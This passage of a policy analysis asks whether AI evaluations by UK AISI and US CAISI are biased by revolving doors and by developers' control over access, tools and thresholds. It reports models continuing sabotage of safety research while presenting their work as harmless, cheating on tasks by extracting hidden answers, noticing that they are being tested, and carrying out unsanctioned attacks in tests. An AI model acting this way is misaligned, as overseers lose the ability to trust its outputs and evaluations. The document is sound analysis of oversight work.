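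In the other version, Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, but gave no reason. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction removed this. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the onboarding account in July, when Fall resigned.

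The two versions are partly compatible, since someone can spend four days in a new job while still completing the paperwork. They differ on whether Burns had become director and whether the White House intervened. Neither suggests that he did anything wrong, and he had no time to influence a test. If his time at Anthropic was the reason, the administration was not applying a general rule against people from AI developers, because it kept Christiano. Hostility to one company would explain their different treatment better than concern about conflicts of interest.

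Matt Clifford's case is better documented. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI research. ARIA is not a testing body, so the case offers no evidence about whether a former official biased a test, but it shows how the British government handled a conflict of interest involving a frontier developer.

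Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Matt Clifford intended to work for Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). They decided that he could also keep his job at ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. The appointment became public on 2 September. Clifford would manage Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Two days later, Chi Onwurah of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want the new job to distract from its work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out.

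Clifford stayed until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal (standing aside from particular decisions). In reply, McDonald expressed confidence in the safeguards but gave no example of such a conflict.

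Recusal would be harder at a testing body. ARIA funds work in many fields, and its chair could leave the room when Anthropic came up. There are so few frontier developers to test that a director of CAISI who could not deal with one of them would be unable to do a large part of the job.

### What studies of other officials found

Barney Frank, a former congressman, said that criticising a company and then hoping it would hire you "goes against what we know about human nature". The economist Elisabeth Kempf quotes him in *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), but adds that theory alone doesn't settle the question, because employers may want skilled people more than compliant ones. Researchers have tested this in studies of patent examiners, SEC lawyers and credit analysts.

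The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. Many of its examiners leave for law firms that file patent applications on behalf of inventors, and they often earn much more there. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched examiners' later jobs to about a million decisions made between 2001 and 2016. They describe an examiner's behaviour with an equation:

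y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how generously the examiner treats a firm, and x is how much she wants to work there. The treatment she sincerely thinks the firm deserves is split into η, which may be related to her wish to work there, and ε, which is not. Capture means that θ is greater than zero, so that wanting the job makes her more generous.

A patent examiner might approve a firm's applications because they are good, and want to work there for the same reason. Her record would then look like favouritism even if she had shown the firm none. Tabakovic and Wollmann reduced this problem by comparing how each examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm. The patent office also assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked.

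Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited the patents granted to future employers 21% to 27% less often, a sign that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

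SEC lawyers behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) covers 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The paper measures their toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

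Lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the SEC. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined an average firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation had led to 28% higher damages, and were about 7% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and about 7% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. This fits the human capital hypothesis. On a few measures, however, lawyers were weaker if they worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

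deHaan and colleagues also provide rare evidence about loyalty to a past employer. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, those who had come to the SEC from private law firms did not get systematically different results from their colleagues. But their former employers were law firms, not the companies accused of misconduct. A tester who has worked for OpenAI and now tests its models has a closer connection.

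Credit analysts are private employees, but like testers they judge companies that may later hire them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies for the same firms. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated their ratings of future employers but not of other firms. The inflation was modest, roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary.

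Kempf found that analysts at the rating agency Moody's who later joined firms they had rated were more accurate overall than those who did not. On average, they rated their future employers no less accurately than other analysts did, but their accuracy on those employers began to decline in their last year at Moody's, as ProMarket reported.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies partly measured different things. deHaan and colleagues asked whether lawyers who left were tough in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether examiners were generous to a particular firm. The same person can be tough in general and generous to one firm. Kempf's analysts come close to this, since they were good at their jobs but less reliable about a future employer just before they left.

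The study of SEC lawyers by deHaan and colleagues covers only cases that led to charges, because the SEC does not release data on companies it investigated but never charged. The study would therefore miss a lawyer quietly dropping a case against a potential employer's client. The researchers looked for indirect signs of this in cases that attracted heavy press coverage, where lawyers had less freedom to drop charges, and found none. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, still doubts that such studies can detect subtler effects, and explains why in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

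How closely others check the work probably matters too. Supervisors at the patent office must approve every decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp" because supervisors are busy and rewarded for output. An SEC lawyer, by contrast, has to persuade colleagues, opposing counsel and sometimes a judge. Employers' motives also differ. A firm that defends clients in court wants lawyers who can win, and a record of tough cases is good evidence that they can. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that researchers' conclusions depend on which agency they study.

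AI testing has features of both the patent office and the SEC. Like credit analysts, testers may go to work for the company whose product they judged. The patent results suggest that the temptation to be lenient will be greater when developers are hiring quickly. But testers work in teams, and outsiders can sometimes repeat tests on public models. Developers also want to hire people who can find flaws, which gives testers a reason to be tough, at least in private. A single tester therefore probably couldn't hide a major failure, but could more easily soften a grade or drop a follow-up test that nobody else had planned.

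In AI testing, too, it is hard to tell favouritism from honest admiration for a firm. Testers who care about safety may choose to join the developer they consider safest. They would have given its models good reports before they left, and those reports might have been right. Unlike the patent office, a testing body doesn't have a large number of randomly assigned cases that researchers could use to separate the two explanations.

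It also has too few cases. Suppose testers normally report a serious problem in 40% of evaluations, but in only 30% when they hope to join the company. This gap is about as large as the one at the patent office. By the formula in the previous section, a researcher would need about 356 evaluations in each group to detect that difference reliably, far more than CAISI had completed by May 2026.

### Conflict-of-interest rules and their cost

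Testers in all three jurisdictions mostly come under general rules for public officials. In the United States, federal law bars CAISI employees from taking part in a matter that would affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. Ethics regulations also generally bar new officials from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency gives permission. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer or client.

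The cooling-off rule limits what former officials can do in a new job, but not when they can start it. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the SEC for a year on behalf of the firm's clients. As POGO pointed out, he could still advise them behind the scenes. Under a rule like this, a former head of testing could join a developer within weeks and help it prepare for the next round of tests.

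Under Britain's business appointment rules, AISI's civil servants may need permission to accept outside work for up to two years after leaving, depending on their seniority and the job. The government can also impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. The EU's staff regulations require AI Office officials to notify their institution of new work for two years after they leave. The institution can restrict or forbid a job that relates to their recent duties and could conflict with its interests. Its most senior former officials are, in principle, banned from lobbying their old colleagues for 12 months.

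These rules work best for conflicts that involve a specific company and a known date. A ban on testing a company's models during job talks would cover the most obvious cases, but a tester may have hoped for the job long before talks began. Patent office examiners favoured nearby firms that never hired them, and a rule about negotiations would not have covered those cases. Recusal from a former employer's models reduces the risk from loyalty while the recusal lasts, but it does not address shared assumptions, because a tester from OpenAI may carry the same ones into her work on Google's models.

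Stricter rules would also reduce a testing body's expertise. Suppose ten people at one body can test for biological risks. Four used to work for one developer, three used to work for another, and three have never worked for a developer. If testers stand aside only from their former employers' models, six can test the first company's models and seven can test the second's. If the body excludes everyone who has worked for any developer, three people remain to test every company's models.

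Limits on later jobs can also put off applicants. Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend such limits based on their results, even though those results are the most damaging to the revolving door. They say limits could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder even if it biases them. deHaan and colleagues expected that the SEC would have to pay higher wages or accept weaker lawyers if it barred such moves.

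The length of a waiting period matters more than usual in AI because knowledge becomes outdated quickly. A researcher who spent a year away from frontier models would miss several generations of them, so a long ban would be a serious sacrifice. But knowledge of confidential tests also becomes outdated, so a wait of a few months might protect most of it. The government could pay salaries during that time, which would be expensive per person but better than losing good candidates.

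A look-back review would burden applicants even less. Since 2010, American law has required credit rating agencies to disclose when an analyst moves to a company they helped to rate, and to review the analyst's earlier work. A testing body could do the same whenever a tester joined a developer. Colleagues would regrade the tester's reports on that company from the previous year, when Kempf found that accuracy declined, and repeat any test that looked unusually lenient. The testing body would need to keep the original results and access to the old model, but the developer could refuse that access under a voluntary agreement.

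## Does reliance on developers' access and tools bias the tests?

Testers with no ties to a developer still depend on it for access to the model they test. The developer can refuse access, or agree to a test and then influence the result through choices that look like routine logistics. These choices arise at almost every stage of an evaluation, and a testing law could remove some more easily than others.

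### Where the developer has a choice

Suppose a testing body wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network. The developer decides which version to send. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, while they train and adjust it, and an early checkpoint may be weaker than the model customers get.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second. The newer one completed them in 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, luck alone would produce a gap as wide as three against six more than a third of the time. But AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the first checkpoint to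 look harmless, and it did supply the stronger one. But a developer that wanted a mild report could send an early checkpoint.

A law could require developers to submit the version they intend to sell and to report later changes. Testers could keep a digital fingerprint of the model file and check that the released file matches it. The company could still change the software around the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this software can greatly affect what the model achieves.

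The developer also decides which safeguards to remove. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that private assessors get models intended for the public by default, and "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, when OpenAI considers this necessary. A developer could switch off the filters that block hacking requests but keep the training that makes the model less likely to help with them. The model would then score badly, and the testers might wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability.

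A legal right to examine existing models might not solve this, because a company has to make a helpful-only model through extra training. The law would have to require the company to make one, and the company's engineers would still determine how well it worked. Developers also have good reasons to be careful with such models. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfigured test environment let its models reach the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations, and promised to review its approach to outside testing. AISI has acknowledged that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own tests. A company that tightened its terms after such incidents might be trying to protect the public, itself or both.

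Testers may also want to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while acting as assistants inside an AI company. They could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. They counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%, while GPT-5 never mentioned it.

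The zero could mean that GPT-5's reasoning contained no suspicion, or that any suspicion appeared only in the text that AISI could not read. Souly and colleagues note this limitation, but a reader who saw only the numbers would rate the company that disclosed least as the best. A law could fairly easily fix this by requiring every developer to give the same access. OpenAI appears able to do so, because METR (2026), the nonprofit that Sacks and Erickson criticised, received the raw chain of thought for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

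Developers also choose how long testers have. AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. They run the tests they already have, and if these reveal nothing serious, the developer can truthfully announce that a government examined the model and found no serious problem.

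A minimum testing period would be easy to put into law. But a developer may keep changing its model during those 20 days, so the last version tested may differ from the one that goes on sale. The law could restart the period after every substantial change, but that would give developers a reason to describe their changes as minor.

Test results also depend on computing power, because models often solve harder problems when they can write more tokens (the fragments of words that they process). In one set of hacking tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and says that this understates what they can do. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that recent models would do better with more. AISI chose both limits, but a tester that relies on a developer for tokens can make only as many attempts as the developer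 will support. METR, for example, takes no payment for its evaluations but has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

A developer might give testers a small allowance because it is short of computing power, not because it wants to hide anything. A law could set a minimum, but a public budget for computing would end testers' dependence on the developer's allowance more directly. The model would still normally run on the developer's machines, where limits on how fast testers can send requests could leave them with too few results to be statistically useful.

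### Internal records, engineers and the final draft

Testers sometimes need a company's own records to make sense of their results. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. Sol often cheated, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it ignored them, and above 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

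METR still judged that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company in which the model had behaved badly. A less candid company could mislead evaluators by withholding unfavorable results, even if every score it shared was accurate.

Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from yes-or-no statements about a company's internal tests to full reports and transcripts. A law could require full reports and transcripts and punish concealment. However, testers cannot request by name a document they do not know exists, so requiring companies to volunteer adverse results would be more useful than giving testers a right to ask for them.

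Engineering help is harder to legislate for. AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launch of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the two teams met roughly weekly and that OpenAI built special configurations in response to AISI's results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company was in daily contact with government testers during critical phases.

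If a developer's engineers answer questions about one weakness within an hour but take a week to answer questions about another, they will steer testers towards the first, though they may only find it more interesting. A developer's help can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. OpenAI turned off its system for banning abusive accounts while AISI worked, and says this let AISI find some failures that real attackers would have had much more trouble finding. A law could require a named contact and a log of the company's reply times, which would expose obstruction but could not ensure that engineers were eager to help.

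Finally, the developer may review the draft report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol before publication, as they had for METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood that the teams were checking for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

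OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with private assessors. The contracts require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and they treat results from unreleased models as confidential. These are not the terms of its agreements with governments. Under the private contracts, OpenAI might ask an assessor to cut a confidential test score, which would make a warning based on that score look unsupported. A testing law could prevent this problem by giving developers a few days to identify trade secrets and leaving every other decision about the report's text to the testers.

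### What published government evaluations disclose

AISI and CAISI have disclosed the conditions of some of their tests, either directly or through the companies. In addition to the tests already described, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the April 2026 hacking tests, and its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published the same month, covers tests of four Claude models.

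| Evaluation | Access | Time | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policies | May to August, then continuing | Testers had help that real attackers would lack |
| CAISI: security of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | July, with further probing | A first attempt at a new kind of test |
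| AISI: sabotage by Claude models and GPT-5 | Chain of thought for Claude models only | Not stated | Few scenarios; models might recognise a test |
| AISI: hacking by Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Early checkpoint; up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Not stated | No active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms |
| AISI: sabotage by four Claude models, April 2026 | Pre-release versions of two models | Not stated in the summary | Models could tell tests from real use when asked |

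AISI is open about what its tests cannot establish, but says less about the terms on which it got access to the models. Finding no problem is much stronger evidence after six weeks of testing than after three days. AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, but Charnock and colleagues had to cite Anthropic, not AISI, for this. A public register of testing dates would show whether one developer regularly allowed less time than its rivals.

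### Tools that both sides use

Developers also use tools that testers make. AISI's Inspect, made public in 2024, is software for running evaluations. It gives a model tasks, lets it use tools such as a command line, and scores its answers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that governments, companies and academics around the world now use AISI's evaluation tools.

A developer that runs Inspect can learn the format of AISI's tests and practise on the evaluations AISI has published, which could raise its models' scores without making them safer. The risk is limited as long as AISI keeps its most important questions and simulated networks private. In return, outsiders can check how Inspect produced any result a developer reports.

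Anthropic developed Petri to search for bad behaviour in AI models, and Anthropic reports that AISI built some of its evaluations with a version that was not yet public. Petri uses one AI model, the evaluator, to test another, the target. The evaluator reads a description of a scenario, then plays the part of the user and invents the responses of any software the target tries to use. If the target refuses or says it suspects a test, the evaluator can return to an earlier point and try a different approach.

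Anyone can read and change Petri's code, and AISI changed it rather than simply accept Anthropic's idea of a good test. Souly and colleagues found that the public version often produced unconvincing scenarios, so they built a more realistic setting that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. They worked out how Claude Code operates by inspecting the requests it sent to Anthropic's servers. When Sonnet 4.5 compared examples from the two versions, it judged AISI's to be less like a test 74% of the time.

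The evaluator is harder to check. Souly and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it had performed best in their early trials. Three of the four models they tested were Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself. Testers can read everything Sonnet 4.5 writes, but they cannot tell from Petri's code why it tests one model harder than another. It might, for example, invent situations that are more familiar to Claude models than to GPT-5. This could distort a comparison between the two companies' models even if nobody intended it.

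An automated judge flagged a small number of cases as sabotage, and AISI's researchers found that every flagged case they read was a false alarm. This check protected the models from unfair accusations, but it could not reveal sabotage that the judge missed or that the evaluator never provoked. Repeating the same scenarios with evaluator models from several companies would be a better check. If GPT-5 looked worse than Claude only when Claude ran the test, AISI would know that the choice of evaluator was affecting the result.

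Other company tools raise a similar problem. Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, so testers could see how close an attack came to succeeding. The scores helped them find weaknesses faster, but testers who relied on the scores alone would miss any attack the classifiers scored wrongly.

Developers also give advice on testing methods. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended ways to design evaluations and noted that many older ones had treated models as chatbots. This advice seems sound, since a test that doesn't let a model use tools will probably understate its abilities. Following it may even lead to less favorable reports for OpenAI. Testers should still be able to justify their choice of method without citing the company they are testing.

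### The cost of independence

A testing body needs money to build its own tools and buy its own computing power. CAISI has about $15 million this year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to Transformer. AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding gap was probably wider before, since FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put CAISI's budget at roughly a tenth of AISI's. The UK government (2025) calls AISI's testing team the largest in any government-backed AI body.

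IFP, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work that the president's AI plan assigns to it. A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Another bill would raise the budget only to $20 million, because a House spending ceiling prevented its supporters from asking for more.

Underfunding testers tends to help the developer being tested, because testers who can afford only five attempts are less likely to see a rare failure than testers who can afford 50. But funding does not guarantee enough time with a model. AISI was already well funded when it had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

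Though small, CAISI found two new security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its staff at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then found a way to combine them with another kind of attack. The combined attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI attacked the released product, but early access had helped its staff understand how the system worked.

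### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a useful comparison because testing there is also compulsory. A new airliner cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. But the FAA delegates much of this work to manufacturers' own employees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf.

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service under this system in 2017, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. According to Fortune (2020), the committee's report also named conflicts of interest among the authorised employees and Boeing's influence over senior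 FAA managers as main causes.

In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing withheld the result from the FAA. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House Transportation Committee called this inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule had required Boeing to share the result, which it saw as a strong argument for such a rule. In other cases, authorised employees failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. One had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 without telling the FAA.

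The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is the strongest evidence of capture in the case, because it connects the company's wishes to a decision by officials. The simulator result is evidence that Boeing misled the FAA by omission, which could happen even without capture.

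Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, had denied that the certification system was broken, though he conceded that it could improve (reported by Good Morning America). The investigators were also studying a certification that they already knew had failed, so their findings explain how delegation can go wrong but not how often it does.

Boeing had to submit to certification, but the law did not require it to hand over an important simulator result. A law that gave AI testers access to a model but not to the developer's adverse results would leave the same gap. Passing the official test may not be enough, either. The FAA found that the 737 MAX met existing standards, but the House committee's investigators still considered it unsafe, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*.

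The comparison is weaker on who does the testing. AISI and CAISI employ their own testers, and no developer's employee signs their findings. The nearest equivalent to delegation was a review by private assessors of OpenAI's work on its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. OpenAI tested how dangerous the models could become if somebody deliberately retrained them for harm. It ran the experiments itself and had the assessors review its methods and results, because few organisations outside the major developers could do such work. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This was reasonable for a voluntary review, but a regulator that worked the same way would depend heavily on the company's account of its own experiments.

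If Congress made testing compulsory without increasing CAISI's budget, CAISI might have little choice but to delegate in this way. AI has one advantage over aviation in that outsiders can retest a released model, at least with its safeguards on, while few people can test an airliner themselves.

### Unwelcome findings

The best evidence against serious bias is that AISI keeps publishing results that developers would probably dislike. Anthropic says AISI and CAISI found a way around its safeguards that led the company to redesign them. As with the flaws AISI found before GPT-5's release, though, the developer could fix the problem and take some credit.

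AISI's sabotage tests in April 2026 were less favorable to Anthropic. AISI gave Claude models a record of work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research, then tested whether they would continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier models. AISI published these figures while working with Anthropic and depending on it for pre-release models. It also reported that no model began sabotage unprompted, and that the newer Opus 4.7 never continued it.

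In September 2026 AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Findings that a new model behaved worse than its predecessors are stronger evidence of independence than a list of repaired flaws.

AISI's findings can depend on what developers choose to share. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the deep access OpenAI and Anthropic provided, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. AISI could report that Mythos Preview disguised its sabotage only because AISI could compare the model's reasoning with its output to users. A developer that withheld the reasoning would have avoided that finding, so cooperative companies have a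 reason to share less next time.

AISI could estimate how much this reliance biases its tests by retesting a few models after launch, with more time and fuller records than it had the first time. It could then publish any problems it had missed. Developers would have to agree to the extra access, or the law would have to require it.

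## Who decides what counts as a dangerous result

Even an unbiased test produces only a score. AISI can establish that a model broke into a network in 12 out of 12 attempts, but somebody still has to decide whether the model is dangerous and what its developer must do about it. Developers currently write most of the definitions of a dangerous result that everyone else uses. A company could therefore benefit without influencing the tests if officials judged the results by a standard the company had chosen.

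### From a score to a judgement

Testers start by choosing which harm to test for. "Hacking" is too broad, so they might pick attacks on company networks and leave out fraud or attacks on power stations. They then need a task that stands in for the harm, such as breaking into a simulated network. A model will look dangerous sooner if they make that network weaker.

They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest network, but that AISI noted it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The result therefore applies only to the budget and method AISI used. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, treats any single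 attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

Finally, somebody has to choose the success rate at which a model counts as dangerous. A cut-off of 50% could be too high, because a criminal can keep trying. If each attempt cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, breaking in with a model that succeeds one time in ten would cost about $1,680 on average. Many criminals could afford that, yet the model would be classed as safe under a 50% cut-off.

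Developers' engineers probably know more than ministers about which tasks are realistic and how to get a model to perform at its best. But the engineers have no special authority on which harms matter or how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product.

### How companies' thresholds entered public rules

METR first proposed that developers should commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models became more capable. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. These policies, called safety frameworks, set the developer's danger thresholds and explain what it will do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development,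 but the company can still release it once the risks are sufficiently reduced.

At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks naming the thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies were to consult outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but they set the thresholds themselves. Because the commitments were voluntary, nobody could overrule their choices.

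The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, made a risk framework part of one recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must assess at least four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Each company defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable, but must justify these choices to the AI Office. The European Commission can overrule the company using enforcement powers it gained in August 2026. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

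California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each company sets its own threshold for when a model's capabilities pose such a risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its framework, but cannot impose a stricter threshold.

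*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this division of labour. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so under SB 53 they design their own practices and disclose their evidence, and officials check their claims. The report treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

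OpenAI did not need to change its thresholds much to comply with California's law and the EU code. It covers both in one document, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The compliance document's top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same wording as the existing Critical rating. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier. To prove a breach, a regulator would therefore have to show that OpenAI's judgment was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that a score was too high.

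### AISI's evaluation of the Astra models

OpenAI rated Astra Critical well before AISI published anything about the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. By then, in tests by experts, the model had escaped from a hardened web browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system.

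A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. AISI's result is relevant to the second condition.

AISI designed the simulated network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429 (figures from Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’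 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI supplied the models with their safeguards off, while AISI built the network and ran the tests.

That is a largely independent measurement. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very probably above 70%, so the choice of a sensible cut-off would hardly affect the verdict. But the category came from OpenAI. AISI did not rate the models on its own scale; it concluded that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The evidence that the models meet OpenAI's definition is stronger for some parts of the definition than for others.

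| OpenAI's wording | What AISI observed | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "only a high level desired goal" | AISI told the models to obtain an administrator's scrambled password and gave no method | Well, though the goal was narrow |
| "end-to-end" | The models began without login details and gained control of the research systems | Partly, because a setup error let them bypass the outer defences |
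| "novel strategies" | The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks | Well, though "novel" has no agreed measure |
| "hardened targets" | The network had expert-reviewed defences, but nobody was monitoring it | It depends on what "hardened" means |

AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. In OpenAI's legal framework, the middle tier covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets and the top tier covers novel attacks on "hardened" ones, but OpenAI defines neither term there. A sceptic could plausibly put Zero Energy in the middle tier.

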